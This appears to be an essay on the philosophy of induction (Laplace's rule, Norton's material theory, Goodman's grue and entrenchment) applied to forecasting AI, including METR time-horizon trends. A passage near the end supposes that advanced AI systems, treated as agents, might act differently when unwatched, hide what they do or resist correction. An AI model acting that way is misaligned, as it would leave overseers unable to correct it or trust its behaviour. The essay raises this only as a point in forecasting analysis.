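People can also reach a conclusion without a list of similar cases through inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as astronomers had calculated. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Nobody had found a planet by calculation before. When Le Verrier later noticed that Mercury was also slightly off course, he proposed another unseen planet, and this time astronomers had an excellent precedent. They searched for decades, but the planet did not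 exist. Einstein explained Mercury's motion in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune still relied on a resemblance, because he assumed that the unseen planet would attract Uranus just as visible planets attract one another. But he didn't need an earlier case that resembled the whole situation. When he later tried to explain Mercury's orbit, he had such a case in Neptune, and it misled him into predicting another unseen planet that doesn't exist.

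The philosopher Karl Popper tried to do without induction. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) describes his view that scientists invent bold theories and test them as severely as they can, and that observations can refute a theory but never give a reason to infer it. This might suit someone who wants to forecast AI without precedents, since a bold conjecture needs none. However, a forecaster also needs a reason to act on the conjecture before the predicted event. If a theory about advanced AI passes every test on present systems, that is a reason to trust its forecast only if advanced systems resemble present ones in whatever respect the theory describes. Popper's method doesn't supply that assumption.

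### Draws from the same barrel

Statistical forecasters have to decide what to count, even though counting seems to have less to do with analogy than any other part of inductive reasoning. The condition of exchangeability makes this decision explicit. It requires that the order of the results not matter, so a forecaster who expects one event in three trials has to give the same probability to its happening first, second or last.

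In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series in this way will forecast exactly as if each trial were a draw from a barrel of balls in unknown proportions, with the ball put back each time. They start with some opinion about the proportions and may revise it after each draw.

Yudkowsky uses the same image in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He requires the similarity and common causes that make student essays predictable, and he also requires the forecaster to pick the new case by the same criterion as the old ones. Exchangeability is a condition on the forecaster's opinions, but when Yudkowsky's conditions hold in the world, the forecaster has a good reason to treat the cases as exchangeable.

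None of this requires the cases to be very much alike. Students differ widely, and the forecast still works if the next student is no odder than the rest. The similarity condition is therefore less damaging to Hanson than Yudkowsky seems to think. The brains of early animals and the factories of the nineteenth century are extremely different, and an economy run by machines may differ no more from the factories than the factories do from the brains. On similarity alone, AI might belong in the same class as the earlier cases. Hanson's difficulty is that he has little evidence of common causes and only three jumps between growth modes. Three cases this varied leave the fourth very uncertain.

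### Counting the years without AGI

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the best-known rule for forecasting from exchangeable trials. As Martin and colleagues explain, it follows if the forecaster starts by treating every possible chance of the event, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. One can derive the rule easily by picturing a random mark on a line of length 1, where the mark's distance from the left end is the unknown chance of the event. Each trial adds another random point, and the event happens if that point falls to the left of the mark.

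After *n* trials without the event, the mark is the leftmost of *n* + 1 points. The next point is equally likely to take any of *n* + 2 places in the order, and the event happens only if that point lands furthest left, so the chance of the event is 1/(*n* + 2). This is Carnap's rule with *c* = 1 for a record with no successes.

Suppose the event is the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which has not happened yet, and each year counts as one trial. A forecaster might start counting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, or in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. After *n* years without it, the same rule gives the chance that it arrives in the next *m* years as *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

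| Start of the count | Years without the event | Chance in the next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 1/72 (1.4%) | 10/81 (12%) |
| Late 2022 | about 4 | 1/6 (17%) | 10/15 (67%) |

The two forecasters use the same rule and agree about what has happened. They disagree about whether 1970, when computers were weak and researchers were few, is similar enough to next year to count as the same kind of trial. Nobody starts the count in 1066, which would give 1/962, because nobody was trying to build such a machine then. That is also a judgement of similarity, but it is so obvious that it is easy to overlook. The result also depends somewhat on the length of a trial. Counting the time since late 2022 as 48 months instead of four years raises the chance for the next twelve months from 17% to about 20%.

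A more serious problem is that exchangeability rules out trends. If researchers have more computing power every year, the event may become more likely every year, and then the order of the trials matters. A forecaster who believes this can't use Laplace's rule with either starting date. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter proposed judging a future meeting with aliens by previous cases of contact. Another asked why one shouldn't instead note that contacts had become more peaceful as technology advanced, extend that trend, and expect extremely peaceful aliens. Averaging the past cases gives a different forecast from extending their trend.

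One of Popper's objections suggests that no record, however long, can settle such questions. In Martin and colleagues' version, one theory is that all swans are white, and its rival is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are all white. Researchers look only at swans in Raleigh. Both theories predict every observation, so each white swan raises their probabilities by the same factor, and whichever theory was more probable at the start remains so.

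AI forecasters are in a similar position, because every record they have comes from a world without advanced AI. The theory that a pattern will continue and the theory that it will stop when advanced AI arrives fit that record equally well. Keynes's judgement about position helps with the swans, because being in Raleigh can't by itself turn a swan white. The rival theory therefore needs some further cause, and without one there is reason to prefer the simpler theory from the start. The judgement helps much less with AI, because the boundary between observed and unobserved cases is also a boundary between different kinds of machine.

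### A proposal to base statistics on analogy

If judgements of similarity are this important, perhaps statisticians should admit that analogy is the foundation of their subject, as Bowater (2025) proposes in *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference*. He compares uncertainty about a fixed but unknown quantity to the uncertainty a person would have when about to draw it at random from a population whose make-up they knew. A researcher who thinks this comparison still holds after the data come in can use Bayes' theorem to update the original probabilities. Bowater calls this the Bayesian analogy.

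He has a different analogy, the fiducial analogy, for researchers who know almost nothing about the quantity beforehand. Suppose that single measurements have a known standard deviation of 10, and that 25 of them average 50. The average equals the true value plus an error with a standard deviation of 10/√25, or 2. Before the measurements, the error had a 95% chance of being less than about 4 in either direction. The analogy is between the error before the measurements and the error after them. The error now has a definite value, but the researcher can still apply the same odds to it, though only if they judge the data irrelevant to the error. In that case, the true value has a 95% chance of lying between about 46 and 54.

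Bowater argues that a statistical method is as good as its analogies, and that checking how often its intervals contain the true value is a poor way to assess it. This is a minority view and a risky one, since people can find a bad analogy persuasive, and a record of errors is one of the few things that might correct them. Martin and colleagues want methods with provable guarantees of reliability. But they too say that evidence means nothing without a model to interpret it, and their replacement for Laplace's rule addresses the same problem of independent trials with one unknown chance, so they still need to judge that the trials are alike in having the same chance.

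Even if Bowater is right, his proposal doesn't give critics of AI exceptionalism what they need, which is a way to compare one whole technology with another. His analogies compare a state of uncertainty with a lottery, or an error before a measurement with the same error afterwards.

### Two meanings of "analogy"

Hume's claim is true if a resemblance in some respect is enough for an analogy, since the satellite, Neptune and barrel examples all involve one. A whole-case comparison involves much more. People who make one infer an outcome for AI from what happened with electricity, for example, because they think the two match as wholes. People can make inductive inferences without doing that, as physicists did when they calculated the satellite's orbit.

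The collapse argument goes wrong by using "analogy" in two senses. Its premises are that all induction rests on analogy and that Yudkowsky declines to reason by analogy about AI, and its conclusion is that he has given up induction about AI. But the first premise is true only if "analogy" means resemblance in some respect, and Yudkowsky rejects only whole-case comparison. The word "precedent" allows the same mistake, because a critic can take the claim that no past case is a guide to advanced AI to mean that AI resembles past cases in no respect that could support a prediction.

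Yudkowsky is partly responsible for the confusion. He dismisses comparisons because they involve so many differences, but the moon and a satellite also differ in many ways, and the calculation still works. To reject a precedent, he needs a difference that would affect the outcome, such as the speed of thinking. He also needs to explain to critics why the resemblance behind his own forecast, between machine researchers and human ones, is more trustworthy than the resemblances he rejects.

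Critics make the opposite mistake if they show that any forecast about AI relies on some resemblance to the past and then treat this as support for their own precedent. That reliance is not evidence that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did, or that Hanson's doubling time is correct. To defend a precedent, critics have to name the respects in which AI is similar to it and give reasons to think those respects matter.

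The distinction doesn't help someone who denies that advanced AI will resemble anything observed in any respect, since that person can't even assume that its chips will need electricity.

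## Can each precedent be judged by the facts of its own domain?

Anyone who defends a precedent for AI has to explain why the resemblance they rely on matters. The philosopher John Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that every good inductive inference depends on facts about its own subject, and that no single rule covers them all. If he is right, the explanation has to cite such facts, and nobody needs to accept or reject precedents for AI as a group.

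### Bismuth and wax

Norton starts with two inferences of the form "some As are B, so all As are B". The first is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. Chemists trust the first inference after testing a few samples, but they would be foolish to trust the second. Since both inferences have the same form, the form can't explain this difference.

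Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. This chemical fact justifies inferring the melting point of all bismuth from a few samples. The same inference fails for wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature. The conclusion about bismuth is very likely rather than certain, because some elements vary. Sulphur, for example, comes in several forms with different melting points.

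Requiring the As to be uniform doesn't save the pattern. Samples of bismuth differ in shape and location, but those differences don't matter here. If "uniform" means alike in whatever matters to the inference, the rule is circular. Making it more definite requires mentioning elements and mixtures, which turns it into a rule about chemistry.

Norton (2019), in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly*, adds a case from Marie Curie's doctoral thesis of 1903. Curie had prepared only a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride, but she wrote without qualification that its crystals looked exactly like those of barium chloride. Other scientists accepted this for all radium chloride, though nobody concluded that all radium chloride is in Paris because her samples were there. Chemists knew that samples of a substance generally form the same type of crystal, but they knew nothing similar about where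 substances are found. McCaskey (2020), in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, thinks that Norton gives this one principle too much weight. Curie had extracted her radium by repeatedly crystallising it alongside barium, so she already knew a great deal about how the two compare. That knowledge was also about the substances themselves, so it supports Norton's main point.

### Why there is no universal rule

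The statement "past winters were snowy and future winters will be snowy" implies that past winters were snowy. This follows in any climate because of what "and" means. But inferring from past snowy winters that future ones will be snowy can fail, because the conclusion goes beyond the premise. This inference will fail in a warming climate but works in a stable one, and whether the climate is stable is a question of fact.

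Norton argues that whether an inductive rule succeeds in a particular domain depends on what that domain is like. Inductive conclusions always go beyond their premises, so for any rule there are possible circumstances in which it fails repeatedly. In his view, the uniformity principle cannot license every inference either, because it is either false or too vague to use.

Norton argues that even the advice to prefer simple hypotheses depends on local facts. To draw the simplest curve through some points, scientists must first decide which quantities to plot and which curves count as simple. They try exponential curves for growth and sine waves for cycles because they know something about those processes. The same applies to the curves that Kurzweil and Modis fitted to the history of technology. The choice between an exponential and an S-curve depends on what drives technological growth and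 what limits it, not on simplicity alone.

Norton also denies that the rules of probability apply everywhere. The rules require the probabilities of a claim and its denial to add up to 1. Completely neutral evidence should support neither, but giving the claim a low probability, such as 0.01, forces a probability of 0.99 for its denial. In his book *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton says that anyone who uses probabilities in a new domain must show that the facts there allow it. On this controversial view, a forecaster who knows no relevant facts about advanced AI would have no basis for any probability of disaster, not even 50%.

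Norton insists that his slogan, "No universal rules of induction", is not skeptical, though it may look that way. He thinks that science has been extraordinarily successful at learning from evidence, and that philosophers have looked in the wrong place for an explanation. McCaskey sees a hint of self-refutation in the slogan, because it seems to be a universal rule about induction. But it is a claim about rules of inference, and nobody uses it to infer anything about bismuth or the weather. McCaskey also points out that the approach is older than Norton suggests. On his account, such theories prevailed in antiquity and again from the Renaissance to the mid-nineteenth century.

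Norton's argument has a more serious gap. Even if every rule fails somewhere, some rule might still be a reasonable place to start when nobody knows the local facts. In *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, Kelly (2010) says he trusts The Wall Street Journal more than the National Enquirer, a tabloid, because of what he knows about each. A traditional philosopher would accept this but say that it follows from a much more general norm that has nothing to do with newspapers. Such a philosopher would rather look at cases where people lack background knowledge but some conclusions still seem better supported than others. Kelly cites Marc Lange, who found examples in astronomy and ecology of scientists with very little theory who were right to extend the patterns they had observed. AI forecasters often have very little theory too, so it matters whether Lange is right.

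### Galileo's mountains

Norton treats an analogy as a fact for scientists to look for. This "fact of analogy", as he calls it, covers both of the things they are comparing. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) illustrates this with Norton's example of Galileo and the moon.

When the sun rises on earth, it lights the mountain tops while the plains are still dark. In 1610 Galileo reported seeing bright points on the dark part of the moon, just beyond the edge of the sunlit part, which later spread to join them. He concluded that they were mountain tops. The analogy works because straight rays of sunlight produce this pattern of light and shadow in both places. Once we know this, the earth is only a familiar example of an uneven body lit from one side.

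The same fact let Galileo estimate the height of the mountains. A ray that just grazes the moon at the edge of the sunlit part continues in a straight line above the dark part, where it can strike a tall enough peak. If the moon's radius is *R* and the ray travels a distance *d* before it strikes a peak of height *h*, then

(*R* + *h*)² = *R*² + *d*².

Galileo took the moon's radius to be about 1,000 miles and saw bright points about 100 miles beyond the edge of its sunlit part. This makes the mountains about 5 miles high. He could not have got this height from a list of ways the moon resembles the earth.

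Galileo's inference and Mill's argument about life on the moon both compare the earth with the moon, so the overall resemblance is the same in each. Galileo's inference succeeds because it requires only an uneven surface and light that travels in straight lines.

A fact of analogy is usually a conjecture when scientists first rely on it. Something other than sunlight on high ground might have caused Galileo's bright points. Norton advises investigating that possibility rather than counting further similarities.

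A fact of analogy can also be about what an outcome depends on. Bartha gives the example of a buyer who values used cars by age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If nothing else matters to the buyer, two cars that match on all six have the same value, even if nobody can write down the formula. This form suits historical precedents, since historians can often find out what an outcome depended on without being able to calculate the outcome.

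### What supports the licensing facts?

Norton claims that his theory avoids Hume's problem, which is that any defence of induction that appeals to experience seems circular. Someone who relies on a universal rule has to defend it with its past successes, which takes another rule that needs its own defence, and no scientist has ever worked through such a series. On Norton's theory, chemists support the claim that elements are uniform with other facts about matter, and those facts with further facts, as scientists already do. He concedes that he doesn't know where the chains of support end, but he thinks nobody has shown the ending to be harmful.

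Kelly replies that on Norton's account nobody could have started reasoning inductively. Before anyone had learned anything by induction, people would have known only what they had observed and what followed from it deductively. Their first inductive inference would have required a licensing fact that they already knew, but all of Norton's examples of such facts are things that people learned partly by induction. Kelly doesn't conclude that skepticism is true. He finds Norton's theory attractive as a description of science but thinks it makes no progress on Hume's problem.

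In 2010 the philosopher John Worrall raised a related objection. If we add the fact that licenses an inference to the argument as a premise, the inference looks like an ordinary deduction, and all the doubt moves to that premise. Norton denies that the result is always a deduction, because even a stable climate allows an occasional winter without snow. But he welcomes moving the doubt to the premise, since people can investigate whether the climate is stable, whereas nobody knows how to check whether a rule of induction is reliable in general.

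Skeels argues in *A Tale of Two Nortons* that Norton switches between two theories. In the first, a fact is enough to justify an inference, whether or not anyone knows it. A defender of universal rules could then equally say that those rules are justified because the world happens to suit them. People would also have no way to decide which inferences to make. In the second, people must know the fact, so they need a justification for believing it, and Kelly's problem returns.

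Norton answers in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that scientific claims can support each other, like the stones on the two sides of an arch. For instance, archaeologists used objects of known historical date to calibrate radiocarbon dating, and they now use radiocarbon dating to check historical dates. The claims as a whole still rest on observation and experiment, as the arch rests on the ground.

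Norton thinks that scientists use hypotheses the way builders use a wooden frame to hold up an arch until it is complete. They assume a fact that would license the inferences they want, and must later support it with independent evidence. In the early nineteenth century, the chemist John Dalton knew that 8 grams of oxygen combine with 1 gram of hydrogen to make water. To find the formula for water, he needed the relative weights of the atoms, but to find the weights he needed the formula. He guessed the simplest formula, HO, which made an oxygen atom eight times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. Chemists took about half a century to collect enough evidence to settle such questions, and they found that the formula is H₂O and the ratio is 16.

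This describes well how a science gets started, but it is less convincing as an answer to Hume. Skeels points out that the beliefs in such a network are supposed to support one another inductively, so Norton still has to explain why inductive support is support at all. In *Large Scale Induction*, Norton replies that many of his critics confuse the logic of induction, which concerns how propositions support one another, with the question of what people are entitled to believe. That distinction is fair, but forecasters still have to decide what to believe.

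The outcome of this argument matters little for the debate about AI, because critics of AI exceptionalism and most of their opponents accept chemistry and ordinary economic history, and can appeal to facts from either without first answering Hume. Dalton's position is more relevant to them. People who forecast advanced AI have plausible hypotheses that would justify their forecasts, but they have provided very little of the evidence those hypotheses need.

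### When nobody knows the fact

Bartha agrees with Norton that there is no universal logic of analogy, and that nearly every analogy that turns out to be correct rests on a fact that covers both cases. But he argues that people often reason well by analogy while they are still trying to find that fact, and that under Norton's theory their reasoning isn't justified until they find it.

Geometry provides a simple example. The three medians of a triangle, the lines from each corner to the middle of the opposite side, meet at one point. This makes it plausible that the four medians of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, also meet at one point, and they do. A general theorem covers both shapes, but one can make the guess without knowing the theorem. Archaeologists similarly interpret ancient rock art through the religious practices of the San people of southern Africa. They have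 extended this to European cave paintings about 20,000 years old, although nobody can state a precise fact about human beings that would justify the inference.

Another of Bartha's examples concerns hot hydrogen, which gives off light only at certain frequencies. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought this might be like the sound of a tuning fork or a vibrating string, so they looked for frequencies in whole-number ratios. Their only evidence for a common mechanism was the analogy itself, and the approach failed. Bartha still counts the analogy as reasonable, because he claims only that analogies meeting his criteria make a conclusion plausible enough to investigate.

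Bartha seems to be right about this, and his point applies to many precedents for AI. Nobody knows of a fact that ties the size of one jump in economic growth to the size of the next. Hanson's series is still a reason to look for one. But while such a fact is unknown, a precedent can only suggest what to study, and can't supply a number to plan with. The physicists could measure the frequencies and find out that they were wrong. Governments that plan for an economy that doubles every two weeks, or for one that doesn't, may not discover a mistake in time.

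### Electricity in factories

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

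A typical steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts that drove the machines through belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then place the machines in the order that suited the work and put up lighter buildings, which no longer had to support heavy shafts. But this often meant building a new factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap one that still worked.

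The two technologies would be analogous in that most of the gains from each arrive only after organisations have rearranged their work around it. If this is true of AI, it justifies forecasting that economic gains will lag behind AI's capabilities.

The history of electricity isn't enough to forecast that the lag with AI will last for decades, because firms may not need as long to reorganise around AI as they did around electric motors. Factory owners had money tied up in buildings and steam engines. An insurance company that adopts AI mainly has to change its software, jobs and habits, which could be much faster. But it could also be slow if regulators or customers insist that a person make each decision.

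*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, bears on whether firms must reorganise before they gain from AI. It uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first, but earlier adopters that survived grew more strongly over time. The losses were concentrated in older businesses, and about a third of the losses at older plants came from abandoning established practices for managing production. This is good evidence for the analogy because it shows both a delay and the cost of disrupting how a factory works.

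Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied office work and other occupations in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, from late 2023 and 2024, to employment records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average and had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. This is weaker evidence because we would expect the same result if firms had yet to reorganise or if those chatbots just weren't very useful.

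Both sets of data predate the wide use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so they support the fact of analogy only for older AI. A forecaster who extends it to advanced AI has to assume that gains from advanced systems will depend on reorganisation in the same way, and there are specific reasons to doubt this. A system that could do a whole job through the same emails, documents and meetings as a human employee would fit into an office without any reorganisation. If firms that added such systems and changed nothing else gained as much as firms that rebuilt their work around them, the fact of analogy would be false. If an AI system could plan and carry out the reorganisation, gains would still depend on it, but the delay might be short, which would be a different kind of problem for the precedent.

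Even if the fact holds, it concerns only organisations' gains from using AI. A single AI that improved itself, as Yudkowsky fears, would not have to wait for insurance companies to reorganise, so the slow spread of electric motors is no reason to think its improvement would be slow.

### What each side has to show

Norton's theory helps people who want to reject some precedents and keep others, since different facts justify different inferences. It also requires their critics to produce facts of their own. Someone who cites electricity as a precedent has to argue that gains from AI depend on reorganising work, and can't rely on the claim that new technologies always spread slowly.

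But people who reject a precedent also need a factual reason, and the novelty of AI is not enough. Every untested sample of bismuth is new, yet chemists know the temperature at which it will melt. To reject the electricity precedent, someone has to argue that AI can deliver its gains without reorganisation, or that the reorganisation will be quick. If they don't know, they should leave the question open, because a claim may be true even if nobody has established it.

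The same standard applies to their own forecasts. Yudkowsky's prediction that much faster minds would speed up technical progress depends on how much of research is thinking. Where researchers spend most of their time waiting for cells to grow or a clinical trial to end, a mind that runs a million times faster will still mostly have to wait.

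## Which features of AI can be projected from past cases?

To use the fact that samples of an element share properties, chemists must first class their samples as bismuth rather than as grey things or things from a particular cupboard. AI forecasters must also choose a classification, but they have less to guide them. They can describe today's systems as computer programs, technologies or agents, and people have learned different things about each. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman showed that changing the description can reverse a prediction while the evidence stays the same. A predicate is a term that applies to some things and not to others, and Goodman asked which predicates are projectible, meaning that their observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones.

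### Green and grue

Goodman did not try to answer Hume, because he thought an answer was neither possible nor necessary (Speaks, 2006, *Goodman's new riddle of induction*). People justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and Goodman held that they accept those rules because the rules fit the deductions they are willing to make. He thought rules of induction needed the same kind of support, so the remaining job was to identify them. One obvious candidate is that every generalisation gains support from its instances.

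Goodman invented the predicate "grue" to show that this rule is far too generous. Choose a future date *t*, such as the first day of 2030. A thing is grue if it meets either of these conditions:

- someone examines it before *t*, and it is green;
- nobody examines it before *t*, and it is blue.

An object can be grue without changing colour at *t*. Suppose jewellers have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green. Each one meets the first condition, so it is also grue, and the thousand stones fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. An emerald first dug up in 2031 can be grue only by meeting the second condition, which requires it to be blue. The two generalisations therefore make incompatible predictions about its colour.

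Someone who expects emeralds first observed after a certain date to be blue can claim to believe that the future resembles the past, since they expect emeralds to remain grue (green if first observed before that date, and blue otherwise). The no-free-lunch theorems show that any record fits many continuations, and Goodman's example shows that each of them can be described as resembling the past.

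Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second predicate, "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* that are blue and to things not examined before *t* that are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen", so for that person the definition of "green" would mention a date.

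### Entrenchment

Goodman admitted in a 1947 letter that he could not define projectibility, but he added, "give me any predicate and (usually) I can tell you whether it is projectible" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, 2014). His theory tries to explain this ability in terms of the predicates people have relied on before.

The theory applies only to hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted, meaning that people have observed at least one instance and no counterexample, and some cases remain unobserved. People project a hypothesis when they adopt it under these conditions. A predicate becomes more entrenched each time people project it or another predicate that applies to the same things, so every French prediction about things that are "vert" further entrenches "green". People have projected "green" very often, about leaves, gems and unripe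 fruit, but hardly anyone has projected "grue".

Goodman published a simplified version of his rules with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler in 1970. In that version, one hypothesis overrides another if the two conflict, the first is clearly better entrenched, and the first does not conflict with an even better entrenched hypothesis. "All emeralds are green" therefore overrides "all emeralds are grue". If two hypotheses conflict and nothing overrides either, the theory supports neither.

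A new predicate has not been used in past predictions, but it can inherit entrenchment from a parent predicate. Goodman's example is a stack of bags of marbles. Suppose someone has drawn a few marbles from bag B, all of them red. Nobody has made predictions with "is in bag B" before, but the marbles in bag B form a bagful, and people have made many predictions about bagfuls. "Bagful of marbles" is a parent of "in bag B" because it applies to the whole class of marbles in bag B. An arbitrary collection, such as the marbles in bag B plus the Eiffel Tower, has no comparable parent.

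A parent can also make an inference stronger. If every other bag in the stack is uniform in colour, one red marble from bag B is a good reason to expect the rest of that bag to be red. Goodman called the general claim that each bag in the stack is uniform in colour an overhypothesis. The choice of parent matters a great deal for a new technology because different parents bring different overhypotheses.

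### Kinds and samples

Entrenchment depends on which predicates people have used, and doesn't explain why those predicates served them well. If everyone's ancestors had used the predicate "grue", Goodman's rule would favour it. He accepted this, and later wrote that entrenchment makes a way of sorting things right.

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), W.V. Quine proposed instead that projectible predicates pick out kinds, whose members really are similar to one another. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one that both count as grue. People are born with a rough sense of similarity, and natural selection favoured ancestors whose sense of it led them to true expectations about food and predators. Scientists later correct it, as when biologists class whales with mammals despite their shape. *Goodman and the Project of a Constructional Definition of “Valid Induction”* replies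 that discoveries about psychology may help people adjust their inductive rules but cannot replace entrenchment. That seems right about the inborn sense of similarity, but it is less convincing about kinds that scientists discover, such as the chemical elements.

Both parts of Quine's answer are hard to apply to AI. Most people find a machine that converses fluently similar to a person, but the human sense of similarity did not evolve to judge machines that talk. An engineer would instead group such a machine with other programs that multiply large tables of numbers. Chemists worked out which similarities between metals matter, but nobody has yet done the same for AI systems.

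In *Goodman's Problem and Scientific Methodology* (2003), Peter Godfrey-Smith looked instead at how people obtain their samples. The jewellers' emeralds are grue only because someone examined them before *t*. If they had left one of those stones in the ground until 2031, it would still have been green, so it would not have been grue. Statisticians distrust any sample whose collection affects the property they are measuring. For example, a survey sent by email will show that everyone uses email, however many people answer it.

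This does not solve Goodman's riddle for someone who starts with no beliefs about emeralds. A believer in grue emeralds would say that the stone left in the ground would have been blue, and that the jewellers have just assumed otherwise. But AI forecasters start with some beliefs, and they can often check whether how they chose their cases affected the results. Godfrey-Smith's test is probably the most useful of the three for them.

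### What "large language model" inherits

A large language model is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to produce text. The term "large language model" has been common for only a few years, so it has to inherit most of its entrenchment from parent predicates. These apply to classes rather than to individual programs, so the candidates are "kind of computer program", "kind of technology" and "kind of agent".

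People have learned that copies of a computer program behave identically, and that a fault stays until a programmer finds and rewrites the lines responsible. Someone who projects this to advanced AI will expect its failures to be bugs that engineers can fix one at a time. The lesson about copies applies well to AI, but the lesson about faults is already doubtful, because a language model's behaviour comes mostly from training and not from lines that someone wrote.

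If language models are a kind of technology, past cases suggest that prices will fall, adoption will take years or decades, and people will decide what to use them for. Agents, meaning things that pursue aims, by contrast find ways around obstacles, bargain, and behave differently when someone is watching. A forecaster who uses agents as the precedent will worry, as no one did about electric motors, that an advanced system might resist correction or hide what it is doing.

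Language models can inherit something from all three parents, because most of these predictions do not conflict. Together, the predictions can even support a forecast that none of the parents supports alone. If a system pursues aims as agents do, and its owner can make exact copies of it, as people do with programs, then a thousand copies might pursue the same aim in the same way, which no group of human agents has ever done. But the predictions do conflict over whether a system will behave the same when nobody is watching. Entrenchment does not help decide between them on this question, because people have made predictions about both machines and agents for thousands of years.

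"Superintelligence" is less suited to projection than "large language model". Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so neither "all superintelligences are hostile" nor "all superintelligences are harmless" has a supporting instance, and neither can be projected under Goodman's rules. If nobody ever builds one, the word applies to nothing, like "unicorn" and "centaur". Entrenchment depends on what a predicate applies to, so "superintelligence" would then be exactly as entrenched as every other word that applies to nothing.

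Goodman had met a similar difficulty in his work on meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he distinguished the meanings of "unicorn" and "centaur" by pointing out that pictures of unicorns are not pictures of centaurs. Forecasters cannot use this solution, since pictures and stories of superintelligence are not evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. They have to start from a predicate that has instances, such as "agent" or "AI system", and argue that it would also apply to a superintelligence in whatever respect matters to the forecast.

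### Does entrenchment favour old words?

Goodman's rule favors vocabulary that people have long used, which looks like a poor way to approach a new subject, but he had several replies. A new word is already well entrenched if it applies to the same things as a well-entrenched old one. A new predicate loses to an older one only if the two conflict and the older one is much better entrenched. And an observed counterexample rules out a hypothesis, however familiar its words. The discovery of black swans in Australia refuted "All swans are white," for example.

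These replies protect most new scientific terms, which rarely compete with old ones for the same predictions. They help less with AI, where forecasts in new terms often conflict with forecasts in old ones. Suppose one person says language models will do most office work within five years, and another says new technologies take decades to change how people work. Observations so far are compatible with both. On a strict reading of Goodman, we should prefer the second forecast because people have been making predictions about technologies for much longer than about language models.

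Appealing to entrenchment would settle the dispute too easily, because entrenchment depends on how often people have projected a predicate, whether or not they turned out to be right. Astrologers have projected "born under Scorpio" for about two thousand years. Observation has refuted many of their hypotheses, but the predicate remains entrenched, and Goodman's rule would favor the next untested horoscope over a rival hypothesis from a new branch of psychology. Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, concluded that the theory fails to solve Goodman's own riddle, and the revised rules of 1970 do not solve the problem with astrology.

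Entrenchment seems more reasonable as a default for people who know nothing else about a subject. Historians know a good deal about why factories were slow to benefit from electric motors, and that knowledge should count for more in a forecast about AI than how long people have used the word "technology".

### Projecting a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the trends that AI forecasters most often extend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon by how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that the model can do. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed at about half of the software tasks that take an expert an hour.

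In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. It also calculated how quickly the best models' horizons had been doubling, but the rate depended heavily on the starting point used. If horizons double every *D* days, a forecaster can project one a year ahead by multiplying it by 2^(365/*D*).

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Projected horizon in November 2026 |
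|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

Uncertainty about the starting point does not explain the difference between the forecasts. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. A year later, the slowest trend gives between 10 and 44 hours and the fastest between 49 and 211, so the two ranges do not overlap. These are the January figures, which METR later corrected. In March, METR (2026) estimated that errors in the assumed length of its tasks might justify cutting the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A correction to the starting point would lower every row of the table by the same proportion. The effect of the choice of doubling time grows with the length of the forecast, from a factor of almost five after one year to 23 after two.

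Entrenchment eliminates some rivals to these trends. Nobody has a record of projecting curves that double every 89 days until a particular date and then halve every day. But "doubling since 2019" and "doubling since 2024" use equally familiar words, so entrenchment gives no reason to prefer either. It doesn't eliminate S-curves either, since they also have a long record of being projected, and the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential.

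To choose between the trends, a forecaster needs to know why progress sped up. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt problems and reward its successes. If progress has been faster since 2024 because developers are using more computing power for reinforcement learning, the faster rate may last only until reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

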